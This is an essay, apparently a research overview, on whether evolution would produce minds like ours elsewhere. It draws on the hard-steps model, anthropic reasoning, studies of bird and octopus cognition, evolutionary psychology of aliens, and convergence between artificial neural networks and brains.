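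"Use the other food in the flask" is a very short description given the surroundings, so this case shows that a trait can have low conditional complexity and still be unlikely to evolve. But it doesn't show that citrate use would fail to evolve in the long run. Another team obtained more citrate-using mutants with prolonged and intense selection, and 65,000 generations is short compared with the history of animals.

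Other experiments start with populations that already differ. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them a different sugar, maltose. The populations grew at very different rates at first, but after another 1,000 generations selection had made them about equally fit, largely erasing the effects of their separate histories on fitness. By contrast, five populations of algae living under high levels of carbon dioxide adapted in two very different ways.

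Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 such studies, covering 17 species. They conclude that evolution is often surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and that outcomes differ more the longer lineages have been separated. They chose the studies for variety and did not combine them statistically, so the survey supports this trend but does not measure its size. Most of the experiments used microbes, which have no brains and hardly any development. If the trend holds for animals, we should expect less convergence between humans and aliens than between any two animals on Earth, because humans and aliens would have no common ancestor.

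### How much did the common ancestor supply?

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. It had no image-forming eye, but it already had opsins, the proteins that animal eyes use to detect light, and a version of *PAX6*, a gene that helps control how eyes develop. According to earlier work that Gavriouchkina and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the gene transcripts in an octopus eye have counterparts in vertebrate eyes. Their own comparisons suggest that the ancestor's eye may already have had two types of photoreceptor and two groups of neurons.

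The 60% figure overstates how much of the camera design both lineages inherited. Many genes do routine work in all sorts of cells, so any two animal tissues will share many of them. The ancestor's eye had also evolved to detect light, not to form images. As with the cell that reads DNA, something that isn't tailored to a design is very unlikely to contain many bits of it by luck. The ancestor probably supplied parts such as opsins, while the laws of optics explain why both lineages put a lens in front of a retina.

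Crabs inherited much more from their ancestors. Scientific American's *Crab Memes Amplify Mistaken Ideas about Evolution* notes that every lineage that became crab-like descended from crustaceans that were elongated and perhaps lobster-like. These ancestors already had a shell, ten legs and a jointed abdomen, so becoming crab-like mainly required a change of proportions. Discover's *Evolution Only Thinks About One Thing, and It’s Crabs* suggests that old genes and patterns of development may restrict crabs and their relatives to a few body plans. If that is why crabs recur, K(x|e,a) is small mostly because of a, and we have little reason to expect crabs on a planet without crustaceans.

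### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how an observation selection effect bears on arguments that intelligence can't be very hard to produce, because evolution produced it in humans. They compare the hypothesis that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10^1000 does. The selection effect is that, under either hypothesis, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

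The answer depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people exist. There are ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so the assumption implies a probability of 100/101 for heads.

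Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number makes them equally likely.

If we apply the self-indication assumption to evolution, our existence makes the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily 10^1000 times as likely as the hypothesis that it is hard to evolve, which overwhelms any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist would have to be certain that they do.

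Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence favours neither hypothesis, provided we compare ourselves only with other intelligent observers. But evidence from outside our own ancestry still counts. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which bats have and our ancestors did not need. If we start out thinking it equally plausible that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure. Octopus eyes are similar evidence, because we would be here whether or not octopuses could see, though we might not have evolved without good eyes of our own.

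Convergence outside our ancestry therefore avoids part of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom apply the argument to the learning and tool use of octopuses, crows and elephants, but they note that all these animals live on one planet, which may be unusually favourable. They add that the animals inherited a nervous system from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have been extremely hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible.

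If intelligence requires a very lucky ancestor, observers exist only on planets that had one, and their distant relatives inherit the same lucky traits. This weakens the earlier argument that an ancestor would not contain much of a design by luck. In a set of slides, Shulman lists a lucky ancestor as one of three ways to interpret clever octopuses, crows and elephants. The others are that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, and that the hard part is getting from these animals' level to ours.

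### Did human evolution require several improbable steps?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our evolution to argue that it was very improbable. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than the Sun lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, since biology and the physics of stars seem unrelated. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve, and that observers exist only on the few planets where it evolved unusually fast.

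His model supposes that intelligence requires n "hard steps" in order, each with a very small, constant chance of happening each year. On almost all planets, even the first step never happens. On the rare planets where all n happen in time, the steps fall like n points scattered at random over the habitable period. On average, such points divide the period into n + 1 equal parts, so the last step comes n/(n + 1) of the way through. Later work suggests that Earth will be habitable for only 5 or 6 billion years in total. If so, humans appeared about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps.

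*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The main reason for thinking each was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once. But an innovation can look unique because its other instances died out. For example, the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium as a permanent part of its cell about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

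The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following, by occupying the available niches or by changing the environment. For instance, early photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late appearance of humans to the long time Earth took to build up enough oxygen. People need at least 53% of today's level to live anywhere long term, and the atmosphere has reliably exceeded that for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. They say their explanation is a testable alternative to Carter's model but does not disprove it.

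The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime proponent of the model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025). He accepts that each step might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he argues that this doesn't explain why we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, or why the major steps are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals similar to the time Earth has left.

The even spacing seems weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because proponents have used it as a criterion for choosing candidates, and some of the regularity may come from that choice. The spacing is more regular than random points usually are. The longest gap between the five candidates is two or three times the length of the shortest, whereas if we divide a period at random into four gaps, the longest averages about eight times the length of the shortest. The empty sky is harder to explain away, although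 something that stops civilisations from spreading would explain it as well as a shortage of intelligent species would.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods in which the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. If the habitable period lasts t years and these delays add up to D, the expected time of the last of n steps is

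(nt + D) / (n + 1).

With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three, counting the appearance of humans as one. His preferred candidates for the earlier steps are the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and of complex cells.

Astronomers may be able to test these models. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If Watson is right, we will almost certainly not find such an atmosphere. Some chemical processes release oxygen without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane as well.

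Most of these steps happened long before any animal had a brain. If complex cells are extremely rare, minds of any kind are rare too, but that doesn't make the minds that exist any less like ours. Only the last candidate, the step from other animals to humans, bears directly on human psychology. Mills and colleagues suggest that we may seem unique because our species drove its rivals to extinction. Shermer objects that Neanderthals had Europe to themselves for hundreds of thousands of years and made far less technological progress than modern humans.

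Rivalry with us also can't explain why no earlier species built a civilisation. Watson notes that there seems to be no fundamental reason why one couldn't have done so at any time in the last 500 million years. The lack of earlier civilisations is only weak evidence that the step is hard. If it takes a few hundred million years on average once there are animals and enough oxygen, a single late success is about what we should expect, and many planets would have time for one.

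## Which parts of human psychology would appear in minds that evolved separately?

Nobody has found an intelligent species from another planet, so the evidence about separately evolved minds comes from our distant relatives on Earth. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, yet some birds match apes on certain tests with far smaller brains. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares a 10-gram brain with a 400-gram one. How much we can learn from this about other minds depends on whether birds and mammals became intelligent separately.

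### Bird and mammal forebrains

The neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, has six layers of neurons. Birds lack this layered structure. Much of the corresponding part of their brain consists of clumps of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in bird brains and found circuits in the DVR that resembled those of the neocortex. In both, some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine them, and others send the result to the rest of the brain. Karten concluded that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they evolved separately.

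Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed this dispute by measuring gene activity in individual cells. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues also compared the order in which chicks, mice and geckos build the circuit. They injected chick embryos at three ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then tracked where the marked cells ended up. In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, while in mice other cortical neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse's neocortex combine signals within the circuit, but the last ones in the chick's DVR are not part of it. Geckos have two such circuits, an upper one that forms in the mammalian order and a lower one that forms in the same order as the chick's DVR.

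The team then grouped 3,123 early-formed neurons from chicks and an equal number from mice by their gene activity. In four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, was so one-sided.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 91,829 cells from adult chickens (*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, 2024). Nearly all the inhibitory neuron types, and several excitatory types in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had clear counterparts in mice. Most other excitatory neurons had diverged.

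They also found that two regions of the adult chicken brain contain many of the same types of neuron, even though the regions grow from separate parts of the embryo. For several of these types, the researchers found no gene whose activity clearly differed between the regions. Shared ancestry doesn't explain this resemblance, so similar adult neurons are weak evidence of a common origin, which counts against Karten's original argument.

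The third study offers more support for inheritance. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Reveals How Brain Cells Evolved Over 320 Million Years*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of brain cell, and compared these switches in humans, mice and chickens. The switches for inhibitory neurons were very similar, and those for excitatory neurons less so. But when the team put chicken switches into mouse brains, the switches were active in the matching cell types, so birds and mammals must still share some of the instructions for building these neurons.

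Experts disagree about who won the original argument. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues treat neurons as inherited from a common ancestor only if they develop from the same region of the embryo by the same route. By that standard the circuit evolved at least twice, though from inherited parts each time. The DVR itself may be older than the circuit. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a comparison of turtles and geckos, suggests that the common ancestor already had some form of it.

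The two circuits could be alike because they do the same work or because they share parts. Any animal that acts on what it senses has to take in signals, combine them and send out commands. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated circuits that grew at the rates they had measured in chicks and mice. The chick and mouse versions developed similar spontaneous activity even though they were built in a different order. This supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

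The circuit also can't be what makes an animal clever, because chickens and geckos have it. To find out whether birds evolved anything like human thought, we have to look at what the cleverest of them can do.

### Can crows plan?

Most research on planning in animals uses some version of the spoon test, in which an animal must pick up a tool now for a task it will face later. Apes and ravens have passed it. But an animal might choose the right tool just because that tool has led to food before, without thinking about the future.

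Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this explanation by simulating an animal that learns only by association. After each step, the value v that the animal places on an action changes by

Δv = α(u + w − v),

where α is the speed of learning, u is the inborn value of whatever follows the action, and w is the value this has acquired because good things tended to come after it. An apparatus that delivers food gains value in this way, and then so does picking up the tool that works it. The simulated animal will therefore take the tool long before it can eat.

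Lind applied the model to a 2017 study of ravens and an earlier study of apes. The ravens had learned to use a stone to get food from a box and to trade a bottle cap for food with a human. They then had to choose one of these objects over several useless ones, 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies. The two experiments are therefore poor evidence that ravens and apes can plan, though they may still be able to.

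Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, ran a stricter test. The team included supporters and critics of earlier claims about animal planning, and registered its design in advance. Crows learned to use a different tool on each of three apparatuses: a stick to push food out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to work a dispenser.

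The crows then learned the timing of the task, using only the tube. They saw the apparatus with food in it for one minute. Five minutes later, in the next compartment, they could take one of five objects: the three tools, a ball or a piece of apple. After another ten minutes, they could return to the apparatus. The test itself used either the platform or the dispenser. The stick had most recently brought food, so a crow that simply took the most valuable tool would fail.

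Nine crows started training and four reached the test. In ten trials each, the four crows chose correctly nine, seven, seven and three times, while guessing would average two. The three best scores remain better than chance even if the crows never considered the ball or the apple. But a crow could also pass by linking each apparatus with its tool, as it had learned in training, and remembering for five minutes which apparatus it had seen. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely but can't rule it out. They suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the crow to see whether it still takes the tool.

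Other evidence of planning in this family of birds is mixed. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review, describes an experiment in which scrub jays stored food in places where they expected to get no breakfast. Canada jays didn't do the same in a later study. The first result may be unreliable, or scrub jays may plan for breakfast while Canada jays don't.

### Tools and causes

The evidence on tools is stronger, since New Caledonian crows make hooks from plants in the wild. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. The crows showed abilities that nobody had seen in them before, but the researchers warned that very different kinds of thinking can produce such a sequence.

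One way to separate them is to test whether a crow decides what to do before it starts. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* analysed only trials in which the crow took a tool and went to one apparatus without inspecting another on the way. One crow was right in 12 of 14 such trials and another in 14 of 18, while guessing would be right half the time. In a later round, a crow called Saturn made no mistakes in 20 trials. Apparently the same bird scored only three out of ten in the planning test, so success with a series of tools doesn't guarantee success at choosing a tool for later use.

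In 2014 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues tested what New Caledonian crows understand about causes, using experiments inspired by Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher. The crows were given tubes with food out of reach. They dropped objects into tubes of water rather than sand, and chose sinking objects over floating ones. They failed when they had to take the width of the tube into account, and when dropping a stone into one tube raised the water in another through a hidden connection. The crows seem to partly understand how water behaves and to learn from whatever moves the food closer.

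*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that researchers still disagree about whether association explains stone-dropping, but argues that birds have more than associative learning. Its evidence includes chicks that, without relevant experience, move away from something they want in order to get around a barrier. According to *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids*, New Caledonian crows can also infer how heavy an object is from how it moves in the wind.

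### Octopuses

Octopuses are a more independent comparison, because the wormlike ancestor they share with us had nothing like an octopus's brain or ours. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Tosches calls intelligence outside vertebrates "a wild west" because it can arise from brains that look nothing like ours.

In 2016 Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba tested how well octopuses adapt to changes in a problem. They trained seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container with food inside, then put the container behind a clear partition with a tight hole. To get the container through the hole, the octopus had to push as well as pull. The researchers later changed the container's starting position, replaced the partition with an opaque one, and finally varied the position at random. All seven octopuses solved every version. They slowed down after each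 change but soon recovered, which suggests that they were not just repeating a fixed series of movements.

Evidence that octopuses learn from each other is weaker. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let octopuses watch a trained one attack either a red or a white ball, and the observers then tended to attack the same ball. Critics objected that the observers might have preferred one colour anyway, or that watching had only drawn their attention to a ball. Learning by observation would also be surprising in animals that live mostly alone and never meet their parents.

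Octopuses therefore help us test whether problem solving depends on social life. Many theories explain intelligence as an adaptation for dealing with other members of a group. If octopuses became clever without living in groups, hunting varied prey while avoiding predators may be enough to produce some kinds of intelligence, and we shouldn't assume that every clever species is sociable.

### Which human traits have evolved more than once?

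To sort human traits, we need to decide whether other animals with a trait inherited it from the same ancestor as we did. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that nearly all animals descend from the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, but only a few are intelligent, so intelligence must have evolved separately in those few. The same reasoning applies to wings in birds and bats. From this we can conclude that the common ancestor didn't have the finished trait, though it may have had something that made the trait easier to evolve.

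| Trait | Where else researchers have found evidence of it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible problem solving | Apes, crows, octopuses | Evolved more than once |
| Cooperation and care of young | Many mammals and birds, social insects | Evolved more than once |
| Associative learning | Most animals that researchers have tested | Probably repeated in its complex forms, but the basic form may be inherited |
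| Planning for a particular future event | Apes, crows, ravens | Disputed |
| Understanding other minds | Apes, crows, jays | Disputed |
| Episodic memory | Jays, cuttlefish | Disputed |
| Open-ended language | None | Humans only, as far as we know |
| Cumulative technology | Possible traces in crow tools | Humans only, in any developed form |

Associative learning is the hardest to classify because it is so common. Lind notes that most vertebrates and invertebrates can learn which events occur together and which actions bring rewards. The common ancestor may have had a simple version that many lineages then extended. But the usefulness of such learning doesn't depend on the animal's body or habitat, so we have good reason to expect it in minds that evolved separately, even if it evolved only once on Earth.

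Researchers disagree about whether jays and crows understand other minds, partly because of a failed replication. Several studies had reported that these birds protect their stored food according to what a rival can see or wants to eat. In 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues ran five experiments with Eurasian jays, some of which repeated earlier work, and found little sign of either effect. They concluded that the earlier results may be unreliable. The birds may also be following simpler rules, such as hiding food far from any rival that is looking.

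Episodic memory is the ability to recall a particular experience. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays store peanuts and wax worms. The jays prefer the worms, but worms go bad. After four hours the jays looked for the worms first. After 124 hours, those that had learned that worms rot looked for the peanuts. They must have remembered what they had stored, where, and how long ago. Researchers have reported something similar in cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus. Nobody can tell from such behaviour whether the animal relives the event, which is what people usually mean by remembering an experience.

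### What if a trait evolved only once?

No other animal is known to have language that can express an unlimited range of ideas. Technology that builds on itself over many generations is almost as rare, although some researchers think the hook tools of New Caledonian crows gradually improved in this way. Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part II* argues, much as Mayr does, that technological civilisation must be a quirky result of particular circumstances because only one lineage has produced it.

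But a single example is poor evidence of how improbable the trait is if, as Mills and colleagues suggest, the first lineage to evolve it can keep others from following. Suppose that a planet with animals produces a technological species once every 100 million years on average, and that the first one takes over the planet within 100,000 years. The chance that a second appears during that time is about one in a thousand. If such species arose ten times as often, the chance would still be only one in a hundred. In both cases, observers would probably see only one technological species, and they would always see at least one because they must belong to one themselves, which is an observation selection effect.

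Pre-emption is more plausible for technology than for language. A species with farms and weapons can drive others out, but it is less clear why one species having language would stop parrots or dolphins from developing their own. If cumulative technology depends on language, a single unusual change in our ancestors, rather than two, could account for both.

### Predicting aliens from natural selection

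Kershenbaum argues that we can predict a fair amount about aliens because complex life on any planet can develop only through natural selection. His argument relies on constraints from physics and evolution, rather than on the scarcity of simple programs, as Minsky's did. For example, he found that a slowed-down dolphin whistle sounds rather like a wolf's howl. Both animals communicate over long distances through surroundings that distort sound, and varying the pitch preserves the message well.

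Kershenbaum expects cooperation to evolve wherever two organisms both benefit from it. On Earth, many animals also help their relatives, because relatives carry many of the same genes. He accepts that kinship may not lead to cooperation elsewhere, since we don't know how aliens would pass on their traits. The table supports his prediction, because cooperation has evolved in animals as different as wolves and ants, but octopuses show that animals can solve problems without it.

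He bases his argument for language on what a technological species has to do, because there is only one known case of language and so he can't rely on convergence. To build a radio telescope, many individuals must share a very large number of ideas, and a system flexible enough for that would probably have no limit on what it could express. So language may be rare among intelligent species but close to universal among those that could send us a signal. This seems right, and by the same reasoning some form of cooperation would also be close to universal among them.

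Kershenbaum also expects such aliens to have art and stories, because our ancestors used singing and storytelling to bond and share information long before they had science. This conclusion is less secure. Groups need some way to bond, but wolves and ants manage without stories, and a species with language could use it to pass on information without inventing fiction.

### Search, disgust and status

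Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, make more detailed predictions. Their strongest example is the search for food. Food usually comes in patches, partly because plants and animals reproduce near their parents. An animal does best to leave a patch when its rate of finding food there drops below the average for the whole environment, counting travel time. A bird that averages four berries per minute over the day should leave a bush once it finds fewer than four per minute, even if plenty are left. Many species come close to this with simple rules, such as leaving after a certain time without finding food.

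People search their memories in a similar way. Someone asked to name as many animals as possible might list several big cats, then switch to farm animals when the cats run out. In one experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch during a spatial search also stayed longer with each set of letters in an anagram puzzle. Todd and Miller suggest that evolution reused an old mechanism for finding food. They point out that walking to another bush takes energy, but switching between topics in memory may take almost none, so it isn't obvious that a mind designed from scratch would search in patches.

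If evolution reused a foraging mechanism for searching memory, that limits what we can predict about other minds. The rule for when to leave a bush follows from the problem of foraging in patches, so we could expect something close to it in any mobile animal that feeds this way. The habit of searching memory as if it were a field of bushes follows from how human brains evolved. Aliens would probably have habits of this kind too, but theirs would depend on which of their old mechanisms evolution had reused.

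Todd and Miller also expect aliens to feel disgust, since parasites are likely wherever there is life and avoiding them is useful. They suggest that aliens might extend disgust to potential mates, immoral behaviour and bad ideas, as humans seem to. The argument from parasites is convincing because the threat is so general. Each extension is less convincing, because a species could, for example, guard against cheats by remembering or punishing them without finding them disgusting.

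Todd and Miller explain intelligence itself by sexual selection. Animals choose mates by signals that are hard to fake, such as a peacock's tail. Harmful mutations easily damage a complicated brain, so wit and creativity could reveal good genes. Todd and Miller therefore expect intelligent aliens to reproduce sexually and be attracted to clever partners. But choosy mating is very common on Earth, and in most species it has produced feathers, antlers and songs. Technological intelligence has appeared only once, so mate choice can't be enough to produce it.

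Whether a species develops status ranks may be easier to predict if we know how its resources are distributed. *Xenopsychology* (Freitas, 1984) reports that ranks generally develop in animal societies where food or other resources lie in a few rich clumps, because some individuals can control most of them. Where resources are spread evenly, animals tend to defend territories instead. Even octopuses form a hierarchy when crowded into a small tank. Status is therefore a likely trait for social aliens who compete over concentrated resources, as members of most technological societies we can imagine would.

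The same approach can predict minds we would find frightening. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species that evolved with another intelligent species as its main enemy, rather than rival bands of its own kind. It might develop an automatic hatred of all other intelligent life and regard peace with aliens as insane. Although selection would have shaped this species just as it shaped us, we would have to know its history to predict its attitude to strangers.

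### Does convergence reach the details?

*Humans in Funny Suits* criticises predictions of human-like aliens. Yudkowsky was writing about films in which aliens look like people in costume, but he objected mainly to their human-like minds. When a film alien gets angry, it shows the facial expression that humans everywhere use for anger. Yudkowsky counts even a creature made of crystal as a human in a funny suit if it thinks like a human.

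He argues that we can imagine ourselves in another person's place because our brain is similar enough to theirs to predict how they would react. This would fail for an alien that had an emotion we have never felt, or that had no sense of humour. Clever arguments that every intelligent species must evolve humour are therefore suspect, because we tend to look for them only after humour already seems natural to us.

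We still need cases to measure how far convergence goes, and they support Yudkowsky's view that the details would differ. Birds and mammals process what they sense in three similar steps but use mostly different excitatory neurons. Crows and octopuses both solve puzzles but don't share our facial expressions. The cases don't support the stronger view that a separately evolved mind would have nothing in common with ours.

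Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence needs nothing like emotion, since natural selection produces complicated machines and has no feelings. The example is weaker than it looks, because he doesn't count natural selection as a mind. Unlike natural selection, an animal has to keep its body alive and choose between eating and running away, so it needs some way of changing its priorities quickly.

To illustrate an unfamiliar emotion, Freitas imagines an animal that is very sensitive to humidity and air pressure. When the weather turns, hormones rush through its blood, and it burrows furiously, smears itself with sap, defends its territory and mates with every female nearby. Freitas calls this emotion "badweather", though human visitors might call it madness, lust or fear. We have no name for it because our ancestors never needed it.

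Yet badweather has the same structure as a human emotion. Freitas uses a definition in which an animal judges a situation, enters a state of arousal and then acts. The animal in his example does all three, and only the trigger and the actions are strange. This suggests a compromise between him and the optimists. States that prepare the whole body for an urgent problem may be common among evolved animals, but the problems would vary with the planet.

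Freitas goes further and says that no emotion is universal, because octopuses are intelligent and virtually emotionless. Later evidence casts doubt on that description of octopuses. In 2021 Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had received a painful injection, and came to prefer one where an anaesthetic had relieved the pain. We don't know what the pain felt like to them, but it clearly had a lasting effect on what they wanted.

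The biologist Edward O. Wilson also argued that human nature is only one possible "hodgepodge" among many, an argument Freitas repeats. The anthropologist George Murdock had listed 67 things found in every human culture, including cooking, joking and funeral rites. Wilson invented a corresponding list for a society of intelligent insects, which included cannibalism, soldier castes and mutual regurgitation.

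However, 31 of the 54 items on the insect society's list also appear on the human one, including education, ethics, law, medicine, gift-giving and trade. The overlap isn't independent evidence, since a human made up the insects, and a word as broad as "ethics" could cover rules that would horrify us. But even a biologist trying to imagine a different society kept most of the items that help a large group work together, while dropping marriage, dancing and jokes.

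### An example: caring for the young

Parental care shows how we might distinguish traits that evolve to solve a problem from traits that reflect shared ancestry. Freitas lists four conditions that favour parental love: warm-blooded young that lose heat quickly, few offspring, helplessness at birth, and a flexible intelligence with a lot to learn. On Earth, only birds and mammals meet all four. He concludes that aliens will probably lack parental love unless they meet at least some of these conditions.

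A rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 makes the problem more precise. Selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, both counted in surviving offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. A human parent and child have an r of one half, so a sacrifice has to bring more than twice what it costs. In ants and bees, full sisters can have an r of three quarters because males carry only one set of genes, so help that brings more than 1.33 times its cost is enough. Relatedness isn't the only reason that workers raise their sisters instead of having young of their own, but it changes who gains by helping whom. Aliens with another system of inheritance would have different values of r, and perhaps different ideas of who counts as family.

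Some features would appear in almost any species whose young can't feed themselves. Whoever feeds the young needs a way to direct food to the right ones, a response to signs of hunger or danger, and some reason to stop when the young can manage alone. These requirements can be described briefly, and both birds and mammals meet them.

The means of meeting them depend much more on ancestry. Mammals make milk, while many birds put food into their chicks' open beaks. A human parent responds to crying and to the proportions of a baby's face. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, because the chick's calls and open beak trigger the same response as a nest full of its own young. The warbler evidently inherits responses to a few cues that usually work. Another species could use smells or electrical signals instead, and its young might look repulsive to us.

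A female octopus guards her eggs, often without eating, and dies at about the time they hatch. The young then have to survive alone, with nobody to love and little chance to learn from an older generation. An intelligent species could live this way, but it would struggle to accumulate technology because every generation would have to start again.

We can reasonably predict that a technological species would have a long period in which the young learn from adults and someone provides for them. It is harder to predict that parents would be attached to their own children in particular. Wilson's insects have communal nurseries and castes of nurses, and in such a society an adult could be devoted to the young in general without caring which were its own.

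## Do artificial neural networks arrive at the same designs as brains?

Crows and octopuses inherited their neurons from an ancestor they share with us, so they can't show whether a mind that started from something else would resemble ours. Artificial neural networks are the only complex learners that natural selection didn't produce. If they arrive at the same designs as brains, the reason may be that both have to solve the same problems. But much of the resemblance may also come from people, who built these networks, often with brains in mind, and trained many of them on human text.

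### Designs that brains and machines share

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes several designs that occur in both brains and artificial neural networks. It attributes the similarities partly to convergence and partly to engineers borrowing ideas from neuroscience, and the balance varies from case to case.

The basic unit of artificial networks was mostly copied from brains. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled a nerve cell as a switch that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. Today's networks descend from their model. Solé and Seoane point to a more independent case of this design inside living cells, where genes switch each other on and off chemically through similar thresholds.

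Neurons early in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and later areas combine the edges into shapes and objects. Engineers copied this arrangement of layers in artificial networks, but training determined much of what each layer detects. After training networks to recognise objects, researchers found units whose activity tracked that of neurons in people doing the same task. The images may explain part of this similarity. One statistical analysis found that edges are the simplest and most prominent features of natural scenes, so an edge detector has a short description once the surroundings are given.

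Wiring is a cleaner example of convergence. If we divide a network into groups of N units, the number of connections C that leave a group often follows Rent's rule,

C = kN^p,

where k is the average number of connections per unit and p is between 0 and 1. Computer chips follow this rule. So do the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and the human cortex, with a p close to the value expected for the most efficient hierarchical layout. Chip designers had their own reason to economise on wire, and didn't need to imitate brains to do it.

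Memory gives another example. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak studied recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them. One had learned to remember whether the last signal on each of three inputs was +1 or −1. It stored each of the eight possible combinations as a stable state, and unstable points between these states channelled its activity from one to another. Nobody had designed these states. Recordings from the cortex during some decisions fit a similar pattern.

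Solé and Seoane also list human abilities that machines lacked in 2022, including language, moral judgement and learning from others. They suggest that artificial minds might have to evolve in a society to acquire some of these. In experiments by Luc Steels, for instance, robots developed shared words and grammar by talking about objects around them, although he had given them a framework for grammar. Language models have since become fluent by learning from human writing instead.

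### Comparing two representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal world.

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The same position in two networks' lists can mean different things, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar representations in a vision model, then the ten captions with representations most similar to its own caption's in a language model. If three of the ten pictures match the ten captions, the score for that picture is 0.3. The average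 over all the pictures is 1 if the two sets of ten always match, and about 0.01 if they match only by chance.

Better language models scored higher on similarity to vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. But the similarity scores between language and vision models reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

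They offer three explanations for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, large networks are more likely to find the best one, and simplicity bias steers them away from needlessly complicated solutions. They also prove a result about networks that learn which things occur together. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

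where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and for sentences. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities.

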